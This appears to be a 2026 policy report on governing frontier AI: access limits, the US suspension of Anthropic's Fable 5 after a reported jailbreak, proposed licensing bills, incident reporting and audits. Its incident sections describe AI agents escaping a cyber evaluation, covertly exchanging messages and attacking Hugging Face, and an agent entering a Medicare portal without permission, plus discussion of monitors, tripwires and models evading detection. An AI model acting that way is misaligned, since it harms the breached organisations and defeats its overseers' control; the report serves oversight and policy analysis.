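Access limits keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. Evaluators can report the danger, but they usually can't restrict access. In the hospital example, access limits can prevent the attack at the second step by keeping the gang from getting a capable model, without making the model any worse at hacking. Developers set most of these limits. In June 2026, however, the American government imposed one on Anthropic with immediate effect, and by December members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let officials block a model.

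### How developers limit access

A developer can release a model in stages, starting with a few users and admitting more as it finds and fixes weaknesses. It can also check who users are and what they want the model for. Anthropic does both in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations its strongest cyber models for defensive work. The partners, which include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, can look for flaws in their own software before criminals have a comparable tool.

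The public can get a more restricted version of a model than selected users do. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released one model as two products on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners, while Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale. OpenAI later divided access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. It plans to widen access and introduce less restrictive cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

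Most hospitals are probably outside these programmes and get the same restricted version as the gang. Admitting more hospitals would help defenders, but it would also create more accounts that an attacker could steal.

How restricted the public version is depends largely on which requests the developer sets its classifiers to block. Anthropic's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of working exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as looking for security flaws. They also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin makes many jailbreaks less useful, because a minor one unlocks only the probably harmless requests, but it also means that honest users get more refusals.

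All of these limits fail if someone steals the model's weights, and American export law provides little protection against theft. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Biden administration planned an export category for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. Giving the weights to a foreign national would probably still count as an export under the general rules. But licensing rules don't stop a hostile state from breaking into a company's network, so the company's own security matters more.

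### How much time a limit buys

A limit on a closed model does not stop a gang that can download an equally good open-weight one. Access limits therefore only delay misuse, and the gap between closed and open models is the best available guide to how long. In December AISI put that gap at four to six months for cyber abilities. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so if the gap holds, open models should reach similar cyber abilities between January and March 2027. The National Cyber Security Centre's forecast is a little more cautious, at some time during 2027.

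Giving trusted partners a model 30 days before everyone else would use up between a sixth and a quarter of that gap. A software company could fix many flaws in a month, but hospitals would still have to install the fixes, and some hospitals take much longer than a month to do so.

Access limits may also lengthen the gap. A laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have copied abilities from its models this way. Withholding the strongest version from the public gives these laboratories less to copy, but it's hard to say how much difference this makes because they can also learn a lot from the restricted public version.

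Developers and governments need tests to decide which models to restrict and when to lift the restrictions. Holding back one model achieves little if another on general sale can do the same things and has weaker safeguards. Once an open model matches the restricted one, the restriction keeps a useful tool from defenders without hindering criminals. A public body can tell when that has happened by running the same tasks on closed and open models.

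Governments have few ways to limit access to open models. The CHINA FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced in October, would bar Chinese open-weight models from American government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill might protect agencies from flaws hidden in these models, but criminals could still download them.

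### The suspension of Fable 5

The American government's first restriction of a released model lasted less than three weeks.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic suspends both for everyone |
| 23 June | A company, Legion Legaltech, challenges the order in court |
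| 26 June | The government lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it cut off Americans too. The order would also have applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

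The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic says the researchers got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In the administration's more alarming account, reported in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

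Anthropic checked how serious the bypass was by comparing Fable 5 with weaker models. It reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same exploit code. If so, attackers could get elsewhere whatever the American order denied them, at least for the tasks in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also reports that, by all accounts, the abilities Amazon described were not cutting-edge. That makes Anthropic's version of the technical facts the more convincing one.

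The officials may still have had grounds to worry. CyberScoop reports that Amazon's findings convinced them that more dangerous jailbreaks were imminent, and Anthropic's comparison could not rule that out because it covered one technique.

The two sides also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" and said it had not taken seriously enough the requests to fix the problem. Several of Fox Business' sources said officials had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test case for Executive Order 14409. A source close to Anthropic replied that the first call contained no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Bove cites a Politico report that Dario Amodei resisted requests to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei could have resisted withdrawing the model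 and still been willing to fix it.

### What ended the suspension, and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure is weak evidence of protection against other techniques. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If they meant the old safeguards too, it is hard to see why the government needed to suspend the model. While CAISI's publications are paused, the public has only Anthropic's summary of the findings.

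The new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5's original safeguards blocked much of their ordinary defensive work. When Fable 5 blocks a request, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers instead. A hospital checking its own network may therefore have to rely on the weaker model for work where Fable 5 might be most useful.

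Defenders also lost access during the suspension. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5, but the order covered Mythos 5 as well, and Glasswing partners went without it for two weeks. The government then restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while foreign partners waited longer.

Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but said the case illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but at least predictable. His criticism of the case seems fair, because although a test had found a real gap in the safeguards, nobody had agreed beforehand how serious a gap would justify taking a model away from its users.

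Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for judging jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposes four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models
- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works for
- **Ease of use:** how much skill and how many attempts an attack requires
- **Discoverability:** how easily someone could learn the technique

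On Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would score low on capability gain because weaker models could do the same work. A universal jailbreak that anyone could copy from a website would score high on almost every criterion. The scale would give companies and governments a shared vocabulary, but the companies drafting it have an interest in keeping models on sale. A public tester such as CAISSI could reduce that conflict of interest by scoring the jailbreaks itself.

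### Legal doubts about the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It is doubtful that the letter had a sound legal basis, according to Harvard Law Review.

The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter restricted foreign nationals from all countries, and it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited the department's power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That power fits the case better, but the department still has to show that the company is exporting something.

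This is hardest to show for foreign nationals inside the United States. American law treats a "release" of technology to them as an export to their home country. A person using Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to a technology alone does not count as a release.

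The department could reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer of the technology, because distillation lets users extract the model's abilities from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the rules on releases to foreign nationals expressly exclude that version. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

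Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that individual answers might be controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to build a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models themselves and didn't identify any such answers. Export rules also exempt software that is already widely available, and Anthropic might have been able to use that exemption for Fable 5.

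The government lifted the order a week after Legion Legaltech sued, so these questions matter most for the next case. A company may comply even with a doubtful order, because a lawsuit takes longer than a product launch and the government is both its customer and its regulator.

### GPT-5.6 and the dispute over licensing

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable. Instead, at the government's request, it started with a "limited preview for a small group of trusted partners" and told officials who was taking part. Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

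*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that cases like these amount to licensing without a law behind it. The government influences which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. A company that has watched Anthropic lose two products overnight will find it hard to refuse a government request. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick encouraged this interpretation when he wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

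The administration formally describes participation as voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 disclaims any power to require permits. OpenAI agreed to delay GPT-5.6, and the delay lasted only 12 days. Still, a system can be voluntary in law and feel compulsory to the companies in it. The best evidence that participation is voluntary in practice would be a developer launching a model against the government's wishes and suffering no consequences, but no such case has become public.

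It is harder to tell which description is more accurate because the review framework is secret. If officials only advise companies, publishing the terms would easily prove it.

The Center for American Progress accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It mainly objects that one administration holds this power without public rules or a clear mandate from Congress.

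### Three bills that would write the power into law

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much the government would do itself.

| Bill | Who tests | How the government can block a model | Main difference |
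|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a release | Models must meet safety standards set by the government |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer needs approval before each release | A full licensing system |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | The commerce secretary can issue emergency orders | No binding federal safety standards |

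Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act would intervene most in companies' internal work. It is also the only one with support from both parties, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before release, which would cover internal models that the current American review can miss. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

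That emergency power would take effect almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of the other duties would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, officials would have to rely on emergency orders and voluntary testing. If AISI's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months held over that period, models would by the end be able to complete hacking tasks about 14 times as long as at the start.

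Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers would still benefit from knowing in advance that they needed approval.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The July version included emergency orders against "imminent catastrophic risk" and penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to her office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). It would also have overridden some state laws. Trahan's November revision would override only less protective state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with her, is not a formal sponsor of the new version.

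None of the three had become law by early December. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), their supporters are likely to have a better chance once Democrats take control of Congress in January, but passage will still be difficult. President Trump has resisted measures that might slow the industry, and he could veto a bill.

### Who should do the testing

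Commenting on an earlier proposal for a release rule, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the rule would bind developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, and that the centre would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The institute also suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than private testing, because there are only about five frontier developers to test and a private industry of assessors would have to be built from nothing.

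Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that the technology changes too fast for fixed rules. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, responds to such proposals by saying that outside testers can help but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

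Private evaluators now have more money than the American centre, so the need for security clearances is a stronger argument for government testing than capacity is. Private testers could sensibly do the large, repetitive part of the work, while the government runs the tests that rely on intelligence about attackers. The SAFE AI Act would need a much larger public body than today's CAISSI. Without more money, the body's embedded evaluators might be too few to follow what the companies are doing.

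The shutdown power in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would apparently not have applied to the incident that prompted the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The bill would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But it covers only systems offered to others, and only incidents outside structured testing, while the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test of an unreleased model.

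### Arguments over binding approval

Supporters of binding approval think a company should not decide for itself whether its product is too dangerous to release. In September a coalition including Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies asked the Senate for enforceable safety standards set by the government. In their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as the companies allow.

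Binding rules could also protect developers. At present, a company may not know what the government wants until officials call with a deadline. A law could state which abilities require approval, what evidence the developer must supply and how long the review may take. After its dispute with the government, Anthropic called for rules "codified in strong regulation".

Delay is the most practical objection. Defenders remain exposed while they wait for a better tool, and a company can lose customers to a rival whose model clears the review sooner. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced in November with the Republican Mike Lawler, tries to limit the delay. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to review a model for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release,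 but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

The deadline gives officials a reason to work quickly, but the most complicated models could be approved by default if there are too few testers. A full 60-day review would also use up a third to a half of the time by which closed models now lead open ones. Officials could make up for some of that lost time by letting hospitals and other defenders use a model while it is under review.

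Political abuse is a more serious danger, because no deadline would prevent it. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who delays one company's model while approving a competitor in which his family has invested. He might also give his own party early access before an election and deny it to the other. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it imposed the export controls, and outsiders cannot check how much the dispute affected that decision. The center proposes mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and a way for Congress to override decisions.

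Anthropic's draft bill would go further in protecting developers. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people.

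Requiring a judge's approval would make it harder for a president to punish a disfavoured company. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. In the hospital example, an attack might kill several people and still fall well below the threshold. A law could let officials suspend a model for a few days on their own authority and require a judge's approval for anything longer. That would allow a quick response to a bad test result without giving the government open-ended power.

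Amodei has since asked for more than an emergency power to halt models. On 30 November he proposed independent safety testing with government authority to block unsafe models, and mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Approval would probably be easier for Anthropic than for a small company, which has fewer lawyers and less money to spend while it waits. That is a reason to limit the requirement to the most capable models, as most of the proposals do in some form.

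Critics also worry about free speech. An official who can withhold approval could privately ask a developer to change what its model says about politics. The Center for American Progress considers this easy to imagine, because the administration has already issued an order against "woke AI". Congress could reduce the danger by limiting reviewers to listed abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and by requiring written reasons that a court can examine. Legion Legaltech argues in its lawsuit that Fable 5 and its answers are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from government controls.

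Any approval system will hold up some harmless models, since tests produce false alarms. For a closed model, the government could accept a somewhat higher risk at launch and restrict the model later if testers found a problem, as it did with Fable 5. The government cannot recall an open-weight model once its weights are published, so the case for approval before release is strongest for these models. However, an American law would also achieve least on its own for them, because a Chinese developer could publish a comparable model without U.S. approval.

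## Reporting duties, incident disclosure and outside audits

Officials deciding whether to restrict a model need some facts that they can't learn from any test. They may want to know how the developer trained the model, what the developer's staff already use it for, and whether it has gone wrong before. Reporting duties make developers disclose some of this. Outside audits check whether a company's precautions work as it claims.

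### What reports and tests each reveal

A test can show that a model is able to break into a hospital's network, but only a report can show that a gang has used it to do so, or that a developer's own agent found a way in and an engineer noticed in time. Such near misses expose the same weaknesses as real disasters, before anyone gets hurt. Reports can also include models that a company uses only internally, which the American review and the EU's evaluation powers largely do not cover.

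A company can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, and it may describe a serious one as minor. Government testers can check some of a company's claims, such as a statement that its model refuses nearly all requests for help with cyber attacks.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, forbids developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A test that contradicted a developer's claims would give the state's attorney general a reason to investigate. It would not prove a violation, because the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

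### The American duties

The United States had a federal reporting duty for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies to report when they trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. No general federal duty has replaced it, but California and New York adopted the 10^26 threshold in their own laws.

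SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It counts the computing used for later training as well as the original run, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting the work into stages. Every developer above the threshold must publish basic facts about a new model by the time it is released, and must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties:

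- They must publish a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, and follow it.
- With each new model they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part.
- Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses nearly the same language as California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main difference, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California gives them 15 days. New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will receive the reports and can add reporting requirements later.

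| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations, for the strictest duties |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened | "Without undue delay" |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | None specified |
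| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The American penalties are small. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. SB 53 sets no civil penalty for developers below the revenue threshold, although they have the same duty to report incidents.

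A company can be fined for breaking its own safety plan, which makes its voluntary promises enforceable. But the company writes the plan, so its lawyers have a reason to make the promises vague.

A well-drafted exclusion in SB 53 ignores the risk from information that people can already get in a similar form from a source other than an AI model. A developer therefore can't excuse dangerous advice about viruses by showing that a rival's model gives it too. This avoids judging each release only against its latest rival.

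California requires its largest developers to explain their approach to outside assessment, but a company that does very little could comply by saying so. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which requires yearly safety audits from 2028.

### The European duties

In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. The Commission can therefore learn about a large model while it is still in training.

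Developers of these models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition includes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act sets no deadline in days, but companies that sign a voluntary code of practice have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cyber security breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved.

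The code is useful because it treats a serious cyber attack as reportable even if nobody is hurt. California and New York mostly don't.

### The October 2026 incident practices

On 16 October 2026, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test highly capable agents. The practices define two kinds of event, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. In a "control incident", an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the limits set by its operator. A "near-miss" stops short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. For example, a misconfigured router might give an operator's agents an internet connection for a week without any of them using it.

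The word "instructed" includes instructions from an attacker, so if a criminal hides a command in a web page and an agent obeys it, the agencies don't count this as primarily a control incident. That keeps the category focused on agents that exceed their permissions by themselves, which ordinary cyber security reporting was not designed to record. But a hijacked agent could do just as much damage to a hospital, so a reporting system needs to cover both kinds of incident.

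Several of the practices address problems from the summer's incidents. Operators should design their controls assuming that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up. They should place "canaries", or digital tripwires, where an agent would touch them only if it had escaped. After an incident, people should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. These checks would have made Anthropic's search of its own records, which relied on Claude, more credible.

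Recovery can also teach a model to avoid detection instead of behaving well, if the company responds to an incident during training by penalising whatever its monitors detected. The agencies therefore recommend that any retraining not make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Before restarting an agent, the operator should confirm that the new controls would have caught the original incident, for instance by replaying it.

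Three of the ten practices cover reporting. Companies should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised, meet their legal duties, and then voluntarily send details of incidents and near misses to CAISSI and the NSA. Where appropriate, they should also tell the public as early as feasible, The Vanguard USA reports. How much the public learns will depend largely on the companies, because CAISSI's publications have been on hold since June.

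The practices may have some effect without being law. A National Law Review article predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company has acted reasonably, which could matter if someone sues after an incident. Legal risk can also work against openness. The article suggests that companies have a lawyer direct investigations, where appropriate, to preserve legal privilege. That would protect the company in court but could keep useful findings from other developers.

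### Who learns from a report

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes incident reporting, which means formally notifying an authority, from information sharing, which is a continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments. A report, like a test result, reduces risk only if somebody acts on it, for example by warning other potential victims.

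The victim of a cyberattack often can't tell that it is part of a larger campaign. SC Media's opinion article *One report, many missions* gives the example of three companies that separately notice odd logins, malicious software and disrupted operations. An agency that receives all three reports can see that one campaign may be behind them and warn others. A federal rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours would help agencies make these connections. The rule was still under White House review in mid-November, four years after Congress passed the underlying law, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had complained about its cost, unclear definitions and overlap with other reporting duties.

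California keeps incident reports out of its public records. This encourages companies to be frank and prevents attackers from learning about unfixed weaknesses, but outsiders can't check whether the state responded. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of anonymized, aggregated information. The office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep companies anonymous, because so few train models this large.

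SB 53 also protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. The protection is narrower for other staff, such as an engineer who notices something odd in a training run, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect them.

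On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would cover the identification and reporting of "serious incidents and near misses" and allow a proper review of serious AI incidents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that many of the details are still unsettled. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, said the effect would depend on which organisations the rules covered and how they defined "frontier" and "incident". The amendments would do little about mistakes in a developer's own tests if they applied only to the British services that use its models.

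### Hugging Face

An incident from July 2026 shows what these rules would cover. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had been attacked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

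A government test just before release would have come too late, because the agents broke out during a cyber evaluation. An earlier test might have shown that the model would attack outsiders, but it would have been less likely to show what hundreds of agents would do together, because published government tests have mostly studied agents working separately.

A reporting duty would not have helped much either. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

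1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

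Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the attack on Hugging Face, so only the fourth definition could apply. The agents' unauthorised messages might count as deceiving OpenAI, and a hacking test is not designed to provoke deception. But the reporting duty is weak here, because a lawyer could argue that the agents hid nothing deliberately, or that the attack did not make a catastrophe materially more likely.

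OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily in July. Even if SB 53 had clearly applied, the company would have had until 4 August to report, while New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 July. Neither deadline could have shortened the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery, because both periods start only when the developer has evidence of an incident. Better monitoring could have shortened it, and a faster way for victims to ask developers whether an agent was theirs might have too.

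### The Australian Medicare portal

The OpenAI agent that broke into Medicare's statistics portal did so in June 2026, but the Australian government learned of it only in September.

A government test could have shown that OpenAI's agents sometimes exceeded their permissions, but not that one had already entered a particular portal. Reporting duties are meant to reveal such incidents, but opening files on a statistics portal falls well below the level of harm set in the Californian and New York laws. Even if California had received a report, SB 53 wouldn't have required anyone to tell the victim. The state may pass reports to its own agencies, its legislature and governor, and the federal government. The October practices would have covered the case better because they recommend notifying everyone whose systems an agent compromised, but they are voluntary and the agencies published them only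 after the incident.

Swaelens complained that the Medicare incident "took months to be detected and disclosed". The remedy depends on whether detection or disclosure took longer. If OpenAI knew in June, a duty to notify victims within 72 hours would have required it to warn Australia almost three months earlier. If it discovered the intrusion only in September, the same duty would have made little difference, and OpenAI needed better records of what its agents were doing. Swaelens argues for better records, and says that mandatory reporting must come with oversight of agents while they run.

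The two incidents suggest that a useful reporting duty would apply whenever an agent enters someone else's system without permission, however little damage it does. The developer would have to tell the victim as well as the authorities and keep the records needed to trace the agent. This would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, and the receiving office would need enough staff to sort them. A short form for minor cases would reduce that work and would still have warned Australia.

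### What an audit adds

An audit checks whether a company follows its own rules over months or years, across many model versions and training runs, whereas a test examines one version, usually for a few days or weeks. Auditors might choose 40 training runs at random from the past year and check that, for each one, managers approved the risk assessment before the run started, monitoring was on and someone investigated any alarms. If they found no lapses in the 40, the share of all runs with a lapse could still be as high as about 7 per cent (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit).

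An audit might have found the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face attack before any agent exploited them. An auditor can check whether an environment is isolated without predicting what agents will do in it. For example, the auditor can send a harmless message between two machines that are supposed to be isolated from each other and see whether it arrives.

A company can also pass an audit by following every step of a poor safety plan. If the plan calls for a test with too small a token budget, for example, an auditor who checks only for compliance will confirm that the company ran the test, and the public may take this as evidence that the model is safe. Auditors therefore need standards from outside the company, such as the October practices, and testers still have to examine the model itself.

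A company may choose a lenient auditor, as it may with other private evaluators. California took a step towards addressing this in October by passing laws to create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### The White House Accord

The most prominent American commitment to outside audits is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which sets out four layers of control. First, the company monitors its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor or evaluator checks this independently. Fourth, a committee of independent directors receives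 the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two auditors could therefore reach different conclusions about equally good controls. The accord also does not specify what happens to a company that fails an audit.

At a meeting on 3 December, officials and the companies agreed on some dates, which CNA reports:

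| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies are due to hire auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards. This could work well if the auditors help to identify gaps in the drafts, although they would then be judging standards they had helped to write. The timing also means the board committees may have little audit evidence to discuss in January, since a first full audit would need some months of records.

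The accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Other laws might still give it some force. The Federal Trade Commission is already investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). If a company announced an audit and never held one, the commission could have another case, and the company might also have broken SB 53's rule against misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk. But a company could still avoid an audit without lying, by openly withdrawing from the accord.

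The signatories also promised to meet regularly and set standards together. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, because rivals would be agreeing on how to run their businesses, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A public body could reduce that risk by writing the standards itself after consulting the companies. CAISSI would be an obvious candidate because it helped write the October practices, though it would need more staff to keep the standards up to date.

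## Defences outside the model, and how the tools combine

Once a hospital repairs a flaw in its network, attackers can't use that flaw against it, whichever AI model they have. A DNA supplier can also refuse a dangerous order no matter which model helped the customer write it. Defences like these work against closed, stolen and open-weight models, and they don't need a developer's consent. Their main weakness is that thousands of organisations have to do the work, and many have little money or staff for it.

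### Screening DNA orders

A person who wants to build a virus from its genetic sequence needs the DNA, which laboratories often order from companies that make it to specification. Scientists made poliovirus from synthetic material in 2002. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes how private groups then began working to prevent misuse, and by the mid-2000s had developed screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

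A DNA supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If part of the order matches, the supplier checks who the customer is, where they work and what they want the DNA for. It then fills, delays or refuses the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes suppliers as one of the few chokepoints between biological knowledge on a computer and a real biological capability.

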